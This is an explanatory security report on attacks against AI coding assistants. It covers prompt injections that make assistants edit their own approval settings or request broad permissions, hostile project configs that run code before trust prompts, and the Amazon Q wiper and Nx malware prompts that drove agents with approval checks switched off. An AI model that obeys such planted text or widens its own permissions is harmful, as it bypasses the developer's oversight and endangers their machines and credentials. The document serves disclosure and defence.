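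The severity scores range from 8.5 to 9.8. GitHub, which issued the CVE number, gave 8.6, assuming that the attack was difficult and required some existing access. The US National Vulnerability Database gave 9.8, assuming that the attack was easy and required no access. It also lists GitHub's score as 8.5, which is the result of applying the standard scoring formula to GitHub's assumptions.

Microsoft scored the Copilot flaw at 7.8 and classified the attack as local and dependent on an action by the user. GitHub scored the Cursor flaw, CurXecute, at 8.6 and classified the attack as coming over the network and requiring no user action. Yet in both demonstrations, a stranger's text reached the model after the developer made an ordinary request. Much of the difference between the scores comes from how each assessor classified the same sort of event, so the higher score does not show that CurXecute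 was worse.

### IDEsaster and the editor's older features

The attacks on Copilot and Cursor used settings added for AI, namely auto-approve and the list of MCP servers. Editors also have many older features that start programs, such as the setting that specifies a project's error checker. These features were a tolerable risk when only people changed the settings, but an assistant that can edit the settings can also write the programs they point to.

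Cursor had this problem as well. RedGem's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable prompt injection via Editor Special Files* records that the assistant could create the editor's settings file without approval if the project did not have one. Cursor also fixed this flaw, which has a score of 7.5, in version 1.3.9. A warning attached only to the MCP file would not have prevented this.

Marzouk, one of the three people credited with finding the Copilot flaw, spent six months looking for such combinations and published the results in December 2025 under the name IDEsaster. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with tools for running and testing programs. The Hacker News (December 2025) reports more than 30 flaws, 24 of which had received CVE numbers. The affected products included Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Windsurf and Zed.dev. Marzouk told the site he was most surprised that several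 attack chains worked on every AI editor he had tested.

That finding is more informative than the total of 30 flaws. If the same few methods work on many products, many of the flaws are the same mistake repeated, and the makers share a design problem that separate patches will not fix. Most of these products gave a model access to existing editor features, which had been designed for a person who could be held responsible for using them.

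Some of Marzouk's attacks stole data without running any code. An editor may fetch a web address named in a data file to check what format the file should have. If the assistant writes in an address on the attacker's server and includes a secret in it, the editor sends the secret there. The assistant has only read one file and written another, and the editor has made a routine request. A rule that protects settings files may not catch this, because the data file can be an ordinary project file.

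Later summaries of IDEsaster need checking against the original sources. Maloyan and Namiot credit the project with documenting over 30 CVEs, but about a quarter of those vulnerabilities had no CVE when Marzouk published. Their table also lists CVE-2025-49150 as code execution through MCP, when it is a Cursor flaw that leaked data.

### What protecting configuration files fixes

A month after the August patch, Microsoft introduced a broader defence in VS Code 1.104, released on 12 September according to GitHub (2025). It made the assistant ask before editing certain files, because changes to configuration could have "immediate negative side-effects on your machine" (*August 2025 (version 1.104)*, 2025). By default, these files are the project's settings, environment files and a limited set of other known files, and developers can add their own patterns.

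The broader rule was necessary because auto-approve was only one of the dangerous settings. When Microsoft asked Rehberger for more information, he pointed out that Copilot could also write the file that defines a project's tasks and add malicious MCP servers. He later noted that many developers use several assistants on one project, so one assistant could change another's list of permitted commands. He thinks threat modelling should easily catch such flaws.

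Unlike training the model to resist injections, this kind of protection still works after an injection has succeeded. The software around the model checks the file's name against a list and asks the developer to approve the change, so an attacker who can only plant text needs the developer's agreement to change the settings. The assistant can still edit other project files without approval. Rehberger would prefer approval for all edits, which would close more gaps but bring back the constant interruptions that the assistants' makers were trying to avoid.

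### What it misses

The list has to include every file that can cause a program to run, and new features keep adding more such files. In November 2025 Microsoft recorded another Copilot flaw from Marzouk's project, CVE-2025-64660, with a score of 8.0. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes it to improper access control. The flaw involved workspace files, which can also hold editor settings. By then Microsoft had patched auto-approve and introduced the broader confirmation rule.

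A complete list of protected files can still fail if the software compares file names incorrectly. Cursor's check was case-sensitive, but many computers ignore case in file names. According to Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory*, an injection could exploit this mismatch to change a protected file and run code. The flaw, CVE-2025-59944, affected versions up to 1.6.23, and Cursor fixed it in 1.7. The fixes made after CurXecute had therefore not removed it.

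A file's name may also conceal where an edit will end up. A symbolic link is a folder entry that leads to a file elsewhere, so a harmless-looking name can stand for a sensitive file. Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that nearly all the assistants they examined mishandled links leading outside the project. In July 2026 Wiz's *GhostApproval* described how such links could also mislead a developer at the approval prompt, which might show a harmless project file while the edit changed something outside the project. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* lists Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf as affected.

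Software can avoid this by finding the real destination before it checks the list and asks the developer, but it must do so for every tool that can write files. The security company Hacktron found that one editing tool in VS Code did not check the destination when it renamed a file, which left a gap in the confirmation rule. Terminal commands can change files too. One of the eight assistants in Lee and colleagues' study had no file-editing tools and did everything through the terminal, so a check on editing tools would have had no effect.

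Some assistants can bypass approval without changing a file. In another of the eight, the model marked each proposed command as needing approval or not, and the surrounding software accepted the mark. An injection could therefore make the model mark a dangerous command as not needing approval. As in Copilot, the design flaw is that the assistant controls its own permissions, but here the permission is in the model's output, so a list of protected files doesn't cover it.

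Makers could instead keep permission settings outside the project. A downloaded repository could then no longer supply its own, but the settings would be safe from the assistant only if it could not write to the new location. Lee and colleagues found one product that would write anywhere on the machine without approval, including the places from which the computer starts programs at login. Aim reported that the file CurXecute changed was already outside the project, in the developer's home folder.

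An operating-system sandbox can enforce the restriction more reliably, because it acts on the file a program reaches, whatever name the program used for it. But the sandbox has to cover everything that can write on the assistant's behalf. VS Code's sandbox doesn't cover the built-in editing tools, which still depend on the confirmation rule. Attackers can also target the confirmation itself. *From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that text planted in repositories made assistants, including Claude Code and Codex, request dangerously broad standing permissions in 58 per cent of tests.

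## Project files that start programs when a folder is opened

An attacker does not need prompt injection if a project contains hostile configuration, because the surrounding software starts the programs listed in the configuration. These may be MCP servers, build tasks or helpers for Git, which most projects use to record changes to their files. Some start before the developer has typed a request.

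The developer's protection at this point is a prompt asking them to approve either the whole folder or one MCP server. In Cursor, an approval stayed valid after the approved command changed. Claude Code ran some commands before the developer answered, and Amazon Q Developer started a project's MCP servers without asking about them.

### MCPoison

Each time a developer opened a project, Cursor looked in the project's configuration folder for MCP servers. It asked for approval the first time it found a server and stored the answer under the server's name, but on later openings it did not check whether the server's command had changed. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), researchers at the security company Check Point, named this flaw MCPoison in *CVE-2025-54136*.

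Suppose someone with write access to a shared project adds an MCP server whose command only prints a line of text. A colleague opens the project in Cursor, sees that the command is harmless and approves it. Later, the attacker replaces the command but keeps the server's name. When the colleague next downloads the latest version of the project, Cursor runs the new command without asking for approval again. It also runs the command whenever the colleague reopens the project, so the attacker can regain access after losing it. In Check Point's demonstration, the replacement command gave the researchers remote control of the machine.

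The colleague in this example made no mistake, because the command was harmless when they approved it. The project's history would show the later change, but they would have to check for it after every update.

The attack needs an insider, a stolen account or some other way to change the project. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the attacker must be able to write to a branch the victim is using, or to files on the victim's machine, and the victim must already have approved a server. GitHub treated this write access as a high privilege and scored the flaw 7.2, while the US National Vulnerability Database treated it as a low one and scored the flaw 8.8.

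CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 4 August 2025. In November 2026, a statistical model called EPSS forecast about a 32 per cent chance that attackers would try to use the flaw in the next 30 days, which is higher than its figure for 98 per cent of recorded flaws.

Check Point reported MCPoison on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, so the researchers tested the new version. They found that any change to a server's entry, even an added space, now makes Cursor ask for approval again.

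This ties the approval to the text of the entry, which is much safer than tying it to a name, but not necessarily to the program that runs. An entry can name a script stored elsewhere in the project, and someone could edit that script without changing the entry. Charikov and colleagues describe the new check only for changes to the configuration, so a developer who approves such an entry should probably assume that the approval also covers future versions of the script.

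### Claude Code's trust question

Claude Code can read a team's shared settings from a file in the project. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that Check Point found by asking what a malicious version of that file could do to a developer who had only just opened the project.

Check Point's researchers began with hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs at fixed moments, for example to format a file after each edit. The model does not control whether a hook runs. The researchers added a hook to a project's settings that would open the calculator at the start of a session. Claude Code first showed its trust prompt, which mentioned executing files "with your permission". When the researchers accepted, the calculator opened at once. They had expected a further prompt about the hook, since Claude Code normally requires approval before it runs a terminal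 command.

The developer had given some form of consent, but the wording suggested that any execution would need separate permission. Anthropic strengthened the warning for projects that contain such configuration, completing the change on 26 August 2025, about five weeks after the report. The new warning made it clearer what developers were agreeing to but did not add a separate approval for each hook.

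The improved warning also covered MCP servers, so Check Point looked for a way to avoid it. Claude Code had settings that approved a project's MCP servers automatically, so that teams didn't have to approve them on every machine. These settings could be included in the project's own files. When the researchers tried this, Claude Code ran their command and opened the calculator before the user had answered the trust question.

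This flaw is CVE-2025-59536. As in the Copilot auto-approve flaw, the software took its permissions from a file that an attacker could control, but here the attacker did not have to trick a model into editing the file. Anthropic fixed it on 22 September 2025, 19 days after the report. Claude Code now waits for the developer's approval before starting a project's servers, regardless of the project's settings.

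The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-21852, could expose the developer's API key, the secret that identifies a customer to Anthropic's service, without running a program. A project's settings could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests, which normally go to Anthropic. Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the key, before the developer had answered the trust question, so a hostile project could direct the key to the attacker's server. Anthropic fixed this on 28 December 2025 by holding back all requests until the developer accepts.

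A stolen key lets an attacker run up charges on the victim's account. Check Point found that it could also expose a team's files, because Anthropic's customers can group several keys into a workspace with shared storage. The service blocked downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers asked Claude to copy a file and could then download the copy, which the service treated as a new file.

ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* gives the hook and MCP flaws a severity of 8.7. It gives the flaw that exposes a key only 5.3, describing it as information disclosure. Donenfeld and Vanunu point out that the first two flaws compromised one developer's machine, while the key might give access to a whole team's shared files. A company with many developers in one workspace could reasonably worry more about the lower-scored flaw.

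### Other ways around the question

Claude Code had another flaw of this kind besides the three from Check Point. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59041* (2025) records that versions before 1.0.105 built a start-up command from values that included the email address in a project's Git settings. A specially written address could therefore run code before the developer had accepted the folder.

The security company Sonar found more settings that Claude Code acted on before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Nizry, in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, describes a setting that named a script for supplying the API key, and a type of hook that ran before Claude Code asked whether to trust the folder. The hook in Check Point's test had run only after the researchers accepted the folder. Anthropic had patched the flaws Sonar found by 16 December 2025, in version 2.0.71.

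In 2026 the problem shifted to how Claude Code decided whether it already trusted a folder. Git lets several working folders share one repository, and Claude Code read a project file to work out which repository a folder belonged to. According to Rapid7, versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 did not check that file's contents. An attacker could therefore make a hostile project appear connected to a folder the developer had already trusted, and Claude Code would run the project's hooks without asking the developer. The attacker had to know or guess the trusted folder's location, which is difficult against a stranger but easier where a company sets up all its machines the same way. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports that the trust question itself was later weakened, after which a cloned project needed only one keypress to run code outside the sandbox. On automated build machines, where nobody is present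 to answer, the code ran without a keypress.

Nizry recommends that nothing that can execute a command or load a dangerous setting should run until the developer has accepted the folder. This is better than checking settings one at a time because it doesn't require knowing in advance which settings are dangerous. The software must still correctly recognise which folders the developer has accepted.

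An assistant may also run configuration written for a competing product. Debian's *CVE-2026-48124* records that Cursor versions before 3.0.0 could run Claude Code hooks found in a project, without separate approval, when the assistant finished a turn. Developers who had never installed Claude Code could be exposed, and Anthropic's fixes would not have helped them. The hook could come from a hostile project or from a file the assistant itself had created, so an attacker could also have used prompt injection to escape Cursor's sandbox.

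### Amazon Q Developer and inherited credentials

Until May 2026, Amazon Q Developer started a project's MCP servers without requesting approval for them. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* describes how Amazon Q's VS Code extension read a list of servers from the open project and started them once the developer activated the assistant. This flaw, CVE-2026-12957, is unrelated to the wiper prompt that reached the same extension in 2025. Wiz and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, disagree about whether the developer first had to trust the folder.

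The damage could extend beyond the developer's machine. When one program starts another, it normally passes on its environment, a set of stored values that often includes passwords and access tokens. Amazon Q Developer passed on its entire environment, which may well contain credentials for an employer's cloud systems, since the tool's users are likely to work with AWS.

Wiz's test program queried AWS for the account it was running under and sent the response to an external server. The test did not steal the credentials, since the response only identifies the account, but it proved that a program started by a hostile project could use them. An attacker with enough privileges could create a new cloud account for later use, and wiping the developer's laptop would not remove it.

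Wiz reported the flaw on 20 April 2026, and Amazon released a fix on 12 May. The extension now shows a warning and asks for approval before it starts a server from a project. Wiz also recommends giving such programs only the parts of the environment they need. Neither company mentions such a change, so a server the developer approves by mistake may still receive the credentials.

Version 1.65.0 of the language server fixes this flaw. The Amazon Q plugins for several editors share this component, which normally updates itself. Wiz says users of that version don't need to do anything more, but that is true only for this flaw. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) covers another flaw, in which a symbolic link could lead outside the trusted folder. Fixing that one requires version 1.69.0.

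Wiz lists six similar flaws in other products, including the ones Check Point found in Claude Code and Cursor. Two of the six date from 2020 and 2021, before AI assistants could run commands, and affected VS Code and an extension for the package manager npm. MCP later added a new kind of configuration in which product makers could repeat the mistake.

### Git settings that name a program

In September 2026 the security company Manifold Security published eight flaws in seven assistants that involved a much older kind of configuration, a project's Git settings. These settings can name other programs for Git to run. One setting, meant to make Git faster in large projects, names a helper that reports which files have changed. Assistants run Git in the background to find out which version of the project the developer is working on and what has changed since the last save, and this could start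 whatever program the project had named.

Manifold called the flaws GitSpawn. The company, quoted in The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), located the vulnerability in the routine work an assistant's software does to gather context, "not in the model, or in anything new".

An attack through a project's local Git settings can reach only developers who receive a copy of the complete folder, for example in a zip archive, on a shared drive or on a USB stick. Cloning a project, which means downloading it with Git, leaves those settings out. The Claude Code settings that Check Point examined are included in every clone because they are ordinary project files.

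Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) argues that this reverses developers' usual instincts, because they tend to be wary of unknown addresses but relaxed about a folder from a client. It adds that web agencies usually receive old sites as folders, since the client never had a repository to share. It gives no figures for this, but the claim is plausible and suggests that the flaws matter most to people who take over other people's work.

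The approval check and the sandbox did not stop the helper, because the model had not requested the command. The surrounding software started Git, which started the helper. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) repeats OpenAI's statement that in Codex the helper ran outside the command sandbox with the user's privileges. The record lists a severity of 7.3 and a working demonstration, but CISA does not list the flaw among those that attackers are known to have used.

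The assistants differed in how early the command could run. The table shows the situation on 1 September 2026, when Manifold published. It is based on The Hacker News and *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026), a developer's review of the case.

| Assistant | When the project's program could run | Position on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at start-up | Before the developer accepted the folder | Fixed by version 2.1.196 |
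| Claude Code, cloud review feature | Before the developer accepted the folder | Still open in 2.1.252 |
| Codex (command line) | While collecting information about the project | Fixed in 0.131.0 |
| Cursor | During background use of Git | Fixed, but paddo found no advisory |
| goose | When the developer started a code review, before any contact with the model | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Hermes Agent | Before the developer accepted the folder | Still open in 0.21.0 |
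| Qwen Code | Before the developer signed in | Still open in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build | At the first keystroke | Still open in 1.0.13 |

Grok Build in this table is a command-line assistant from the AI company xAI. It is a separate product from Cursor, whose new name Smith reported in December, and Manifold listed the two separately.

### Why the Git flaw came back

Microsoft had dealt with the same problem in VS Code in 2021 by stopping the editor from using Git in a folder until the developer had trusted that folder. JetBrains fixed a similar flaw in its editors soon afterwards, and the researcher Justin Steven published a detailed account in 2022. The assistants that came later brought the problem back by running Git when a folder was opened.

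Claude Code has had this problem more than once. According to Nizry, version 2.0.34, released in November 2025, stopped running one Git command before the trust question, but version 2.0.50 still ran five others. After several failed attempts, Nizry found a combination of settings that made one of those five commands start a program, and Anthropic blocked that method in version 2.0.71. Manifold later found the original behaviour again in version 2.1.193, released on 25 June 2026.

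paddo's explanation is that Anthropic's later fix works differently from Microsoft's. VS Code does not use Git in an untrusted folder. Claude Code, on this account, still uses Git but removes dangerous settings at each place in its code where it does so. Every new feature that uses Git then needs the same protection, and the cloud review feature, which Anthropic added after Sonar's first finding, did not have it. That fits the order of events well, although paddo inferred it from the published reports and Anthropic has not described its fix.

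grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* takes a kinder view of Anthropic. The company, which sells a security tool for assistants, examined three Claude Code versions from 2.1.263 onwards and found text in the program that switches off the helper setting. It concludes that Claude Code now does this every time it uses Git. But the presence of the text shows only that Claude Code can switch the setting off, and not that every feature does.

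grith also suggests that the weakness in cloud review disappeared somewhere between versions 2.1.252 and 2.1.263. That doesn't follow from what it found, because the cloud review flaw uses a different Git setting, which Manifold has kept secret. paddo tested 2.1.259 and confirmed that the start-up flaw no longer worked, at least when Claude Code ran without its interactive screen, but did not test cloud review. Digital Matters, in an article dated 28 September, described the cloud review flaw as still unresolved nine days after disclosure. It advises people to use version 2.1.265 or later, which is sensible but does not establish that this version closes the flaw.

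The makers responded to Manifold very differently. OpenAI published three CVEs and credited three unrelated groups of researchers. Alibaba accepted the report about Qwen Code but had not released a fix. xAI closed the report as a duplicate of an earlier one, which it had classified as informative. Hermes Agent's developers did not assess the report despite six attempts to contact them. paddo counts five of the eight reports as duplicates. When several people find a flaw independently within a few weeks, attackers can probably find it too.

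Some of the published advice does not work. Commentators have recommended guarding against GitSpawn with an optional protection that Git added in 2022 against hostile repositories hidden inside other projects. grith tried it on a copied folder with a hostile setting, and the test program still ran. OpenCVE's automatically generated advice includes turning the helper off in the developer's own Git settings, but Digital Matters points out that a project's settings override those. OpenAI advises people who have not updated Codex to avoid opening copied folders that keep an attacker's Git settings.

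### Cursor's workspace trust default

VS Code's solution works only when the trust prompt is switched on. Cursor derives from VS Code and includes workspace trust, but several reports in 2025 correctly said that Cursor shipped with it off. A project can define a task that runs when someone opens the folder, and Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (September 2025) showed that Cursor ran such tasks without asking.

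Imperva's *Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch* describes a similar attack through a setting that names a program for checking PHP code. Viewing a PHP file was enough to start that program. Imperva's researchers then found that someone had raised the same problem publicly in November 2023. The maintainer had replied that workspace trust was off by default and that users could turn it on.

In its 2025 documentation, Cursor defended leaving workspace trust off by default. Because restricted mode disables the AI features that people use Cursor for, the company advised developers to open projects they did not trust in a basic text editor. In September 2026, the documentation still described workspace trust as "disabled by default" and repeated this advice. Companies can turn the feature on for all their staff.

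Cursor has a point in leaving workspace trust off by default, because an AI editor is of little use without AI, and many developers would accept every folder to get the assistant back. But the advice to use a text editor only helps developers who already suspect a project, and most people open a project to find out what is in it. The default also increases reliance on other safeguards. With workspace trust off, the approval that MCPoison exploited was the main check before a project's MCP servers could run on the developer's machine.

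In December 2025, the security company Mindgard reported another flaw in how Cursor loads projects, which let a project supply a program that Cursor would start during loading. According to The Hacker News (July 2026), Cursor had issued neither a patch nor an advisory when Mindgard published the details seven months later.

### The Miasma worm

Researchers found all the flaws above, and their demonstrations harmed nobody. But in June 2026, attackers used the same kinds of configuration in a worm called Miasma. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* examines one infected project, a component for displaying tables on web pages. The attackers added six files in a single change that looked like a routine update by GitHub's automation. The change's title contained a marker that developers use to skip automated tests.

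One of the six files held the malware. The other five were small configuration files that each configured a different tool to run it. Across the campaign, SafeDep found start-up entries for seven tools. Four were editors or assistants (Claude Code, Cursor, VS Code and Google's Gemini command-line program). The other three were npm, Composer and Bundler, which install packages for JavaScript, PHP and Ruby. A developer with no AI assistant could therefore have run the malware by installing the project's packages or running its tests.

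SafeDep decoded the malware without running it. The malware searches for credentials to cloud services, npm and GitHub, among others, and posts them to public GitHub repositories that the attackers created. Stolen GitHub credentials could give the attackers write access to more projects, which is presumably how such a worm keeps spreading.

The file with the malware was over four megabytes, far above the size at which GitHub's code search stops indexing, so a search for the malware would miss it. SafeDep has seen the same disguise in other campaigns, with new encryption keys each time, so a scanner that looks for an exact copy of a known file would also fail. The start-up entries are easier to find, since they are small enough to be indexed and all seven contained the same short instruction.

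The tools ran Miasma's entries because they are built to run such entries, in most cases after the developer has answered a one-time trust question. Miasma therefore did not need any of the flaws that Check Point, Wiz and Manifold had reported. SafeDep says that developers click through the trust question without reading it, but gives no measurements. Even a careful developer who had trusted the table component months earlier, when it was harmless, could download the infected update without being asked again. This is the same weakness as in MCPoison, but on a larger scale, because the developer's approval covers a whole folder whose contents keep changing.

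SafeDep counted 121 repositories where the attackers had planted the files, but that count doesn't measure how many developers opened an infected project or how many credentials the worm stole. The number of people exposed could range from none for an abandoned project to thousands for a popular one.

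## Extensions and plugins that arrive already hijacked

A developer who avoids unfamiliar projects can still receive malicious code in an update to the assistant. The update comes from the product's maker or an official marketplace, so the developer has little reason to examine it. Workspace trust does not prevent this, because an extension runs with the editor's permissions. In July 2025, Amazon released a version of the Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code that contained an intruder's instructions to wipe the user's machine and cloud accounts.

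### The wiper prompt in Amazon Q Developer

Amazon keeps the extension's source code in a public GitHub repository. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* traces the attack through GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity. Its author, Michael Bargury, co-founded Zenity, which sells security for AI agents.

On Sunday 13 July, the intruder's account made two changes to the repository about 20 minutes apart. The first put the wiper prompt into a backup file that another account had added less than an hour earlier. The second altered the packaging script, which assembles the extension for release, so that the backup file replaced one of the extension's real source files. The replacement happened only when Amazon built a version for the public, so any other builds used for testing would not have contained the prompt. The intruder also gave the second change a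 description copied from a genuine one, which made it look routine.

Amazon released the result on 17 July as version 1.84.0. Whenever the extension started, the added code tried to launch the Q command-line tool, a separate Amazon program that lets a model run commands. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the code gave this tool a prompt to wipe the machine and its cloud resources, including the developer's files and the stored data, servers and user accounts in any AWS account configured on the machine. The code also started the tool in a mode that approved every action and never asked the developer a question.

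Opening VS Code with the extension installed was enough to run the added code, whatever the project, whereas exploiting Amazon Q's 2026 configuration flaw required a hostile project.

Amazon removed the change to the packaging script late on 18 July and released version 1.85.0 at 03:58 UTC on 19 July. By then, version 1.84.0 had been the newest for about 31 hours. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installs, but that total includes all installs since the extension first appeared in Microsoft's marketplace. Far fewer people could have received 1.84.0, and AWS's bulletins do not give the number.

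### The build token

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the breach to an overly permissive GitHub access token belonging to CodeBuild, an AWS service that automatically compiles and tests code. CodeBuild needs a token to fetch the code it builds, but this one also let its holder change the repository.

Anyone can open a pull request on a public repository. A second bulletin, AWS (2025), explains that if a project builds pull requests automatically, CodeBuild runs a stranger's code on a machine with the token in memory, and that code can copy the token out. CodeBuild was in effect a confusable deputy, David C's term for language models, although no model was involved in the theft.

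Researchers at the Institute of Information Engineering in the Chinese Academy of Sciences had reported this weakness to AWS. While investigating, AWS found that the intruder had used the weakness to steal the token for two repositories, one for its VS Code extensions and one for the AWS SDK for .NET, a programming toolkit.

According to AWS's later account, the intruder used the pull request to steal the token, then used the token to write to the repository directly. Early commentary gave the impression that Amazon had read the hostile change and accepted it. Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, wrote on the day the news broke, "A hacker submitted a PR. It got merged." Closer reading of pull requests would not have prevented the theft, because the build ran before any review. Requiring a second person to approve every change to the main code might have stopped the intruder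 from writing to it. Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack that such protections, along with credentials that expire quickly, might have made the attack impossible.

AWS made it harder for code in a build to read the token from memory, and it advised customers not to build untrusted proposals automatically. Wiz's *CodeBreach* describes how the company's researchers took over the repository of AWS's JavaScript toolkit by a similar route in August 2025. The project restricted automatic builds to a list of approved accounts, but the check accepted any account whose number contained an approved number. Wiz's code then extracted the token from a program that AWS's new memory protection didn't cover.

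At least three more AWS repositories had the same faulty check. AWS fixed it within 48 hours of Wiz's report on 25 August and found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaw. The JavaScript toolkit would have been a far more valuable target than Amazon Q. Wiz estimates that 66 per cent of cloud environments contain it, and the website where customers manage their AWS accounts also uses it.

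### Why nothing was deleted

AWS says that a syntax error stopped the malicious code from executing and that the code therefore changed nothing in any customer's environment. The official vulnerability record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), states more precisely that the code ran when the extension started but that the error prevented it from calling the Q command-line tool successfully. Wiz also writes that the code executed on users' machines before failing. Either luck or the intruder's choice kept it from reaching the model.

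The intruder said the failure was deliberate. In statements to the news site 404 Media, quoted by SC Media, the intruder called the prompt "a wiper designed to be defective" and a test of whether Amazon would admit to bad security. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* also judged the risk of wiped computers to be low.

AWS's explanation and the intruder's could both be true, since AWS describes what went wrong in the code and the intruder describes a motive. The motive is hard to establish. Bargury points to the intruder's patience and skill, including choosing a Sunday and keeping the prompt separate from the code that fetched it. This makes an accidental error somewhat less likely, but skilled programmers make syntax errors too, and someone whose attack has failed has an obvious reason to call it a warning.

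The intruder's account of getting in is also only partly supported. According to 404 Media's report, which Zenity Labs quotes, the intruder opened a pull request in late June from "a random account with no existing access" and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". AWS confirms that an outsider could obtain a token this way, but it describes permission to write to the repository and does not mention administrator rights. Bargury searched GH Archive for June activity in the repository by the account that planted the prompt and found none, though the intruder may have used a different account to steal the credentials.

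A corrected version of the code would not have wiped every machine that received it, because the command-line tool had to be installed and working, and its model had to carry out an openly destructive request. AWS does not say how likely either condition was.

The record gives the flaw a severity of 4.0 or 5.1, depending on the version of the scoring system. Both scores are based on a small effect on the integrity of the user's system and none on its availability, which is reasonable for code that could not delete anything. But they are a poor measure of how serious the breach was. iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* reports the intruder's claim that the same access could have delivered working deletion commands or a program that steals data. That claim is credible, given an extension's permissions.

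### Criticism of AWS's disclosure

Amazon released its fix on 19 July but published no warning until 6 p.m. Pacific time on 23 July, after 404 Media had broken the story that morning. AWS's own page dates the first bulletin to 23 July, although AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) gives 19 July. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* notes that an earlier warning would have let customers check their machines immediately. A former AWS manager told The Information that the silence was arguably a bigger mistake than the malicious code.

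The first bulletin was also vague. As quoted by SC Media, it described a report that someone had "attempted" an unapproved code modification. It said customers must update to version 1.85, but a spokesperson presented the same update as an added precaution. A customer who read only the spokesperson's statement could reasonably have left version 1.84.0 installed. By 25 July, AWS was saying plainly that it had distributed malicious code, and it told customers to remove every copy of 1.84.0.

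Quinn questioned how AWS could know that no customer had lost anything. The prompt included an instruction to log the deletions in a file on the victim's own machine, which Amazon could not inspect. The syntax error largely resolves this objection, because the same error should have stopped the code on every machine. Quinn also wrote that Amazon learned of the breach from a reporter's questions. But according to the first bulletin, AWS's security staff found the change during a forensic analysis that followed the researchers' report.

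Bargury's criticism is harder to answer because it concerns what else the intruder might have done. On the blog mbgsec (2025), he writes that the token gave access to AWS Toolkit and another editor extension as well as Amazon Q. Through The Stack, he asked AWS when the intruder stole the tokens, what permissions they carried and which repositories had been vulnerable. He also suspected that the weakness extended well beyond the two repositories AWS had named. A few weeks later, Wiz found a similar weakness in four others, which suggests he was right to worry.

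Outside researchers had trouble checking what had happened because the evidence was disappearing. The intruder's GitHub account and repositories vanished soon after the story broke, and The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be having related material deleted. Removing hostile code from public view is a normal precaution, but here it also removed the proposals that would have shown how and when the theft happened. Bargury had looked at the code in one of the repositories the day before it disappeared, but could not go back to it.

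### An order with no outsider to distrust

Makers train models to treat web pages, files and tool results with more suspicion than the user's requests. This defence relies on the surrounding software to pass on the user's words faithfully. In version 1.84.0, the extension itself launched the command-line tool and put its own prompt where a developer's request would normally go. If the call had worked, the prompt would have looked to the model like a request from its user rather than text from a web page or issue comment.

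Better separation of instructions from data would not have helped, because even a model that separated them perfectly would have treated the wiper prompt as an instruction. It could still have refused such a destructive request, and many models probably would. But developers sometimes want to clear a test machine or delete everything in an old cloud account, so a model that always refused would be less useful. And an attacker can always ask for something that looks more ordinary.

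The approval check would not have helped either, because the program that starts the command-line tool can skip it. That option is useful for scheduled jobs that run with nobody present. Amazon's design assumed that whoever skipped approval was acting for the developer. Removing the option would block this particular attack, but a hijacked extension could still run its deletion commands itself, without a model.

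Moore told The Stack, "AI wasn't the problem. It was the bait." That fairly describes the break-in, which relied on a familiar kind of credential theft, and it fits the intruder's stated aim of making a point about AI security. But the model would also have had a practical role, because the prompt left it to find out which cloud accounts a machine could reach and to work through them. An attacker would otherwise have to program those steps in advance.

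### The Nx malware and the assistants already installed

Attackers who control another program on the machine can use the same method without changing the assistant's own code. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects that has about six million installs a week. The incident is known as s1ngularity and has the identifier CVE-2025-10894. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025) records that the malware collected credentials and posted them to GitHub under the victims' own accounts.

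npm lets a package run a script on the developer's machine during installation. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) describes what the attackers' script did on macOS and Linux. It looked for the command-line versions of Claude Code, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q, and started them with their permission checks switched off. It then gave them a prompt to search the disk for files such as cryptocurrency wallets and access keys, and to write a list of their locations. The script itself read the listed files and uploaded the contents to a public repository.

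The prompt was far milder than the one in Amazon Q. It contained no order to delete or send anything, and one version described the task as a search for text files. Developers often ask assistants to find files, and nothing in the request reveals that another program will steal whatever the model lists. A model is therefore much less likely to refuse this prompt because of its content than the Amazon Q prompt, where a refusal might have stopped the wiper.

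Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares the method to "living off the land", which means attacking a machine with trusted tools already installed on it. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, calls the attack the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools for reconnaissance and theft. The Amazon Q prompt had appeared six weeks earlier and was meant to start one of the same tools in much the same way, but it never succeeded.

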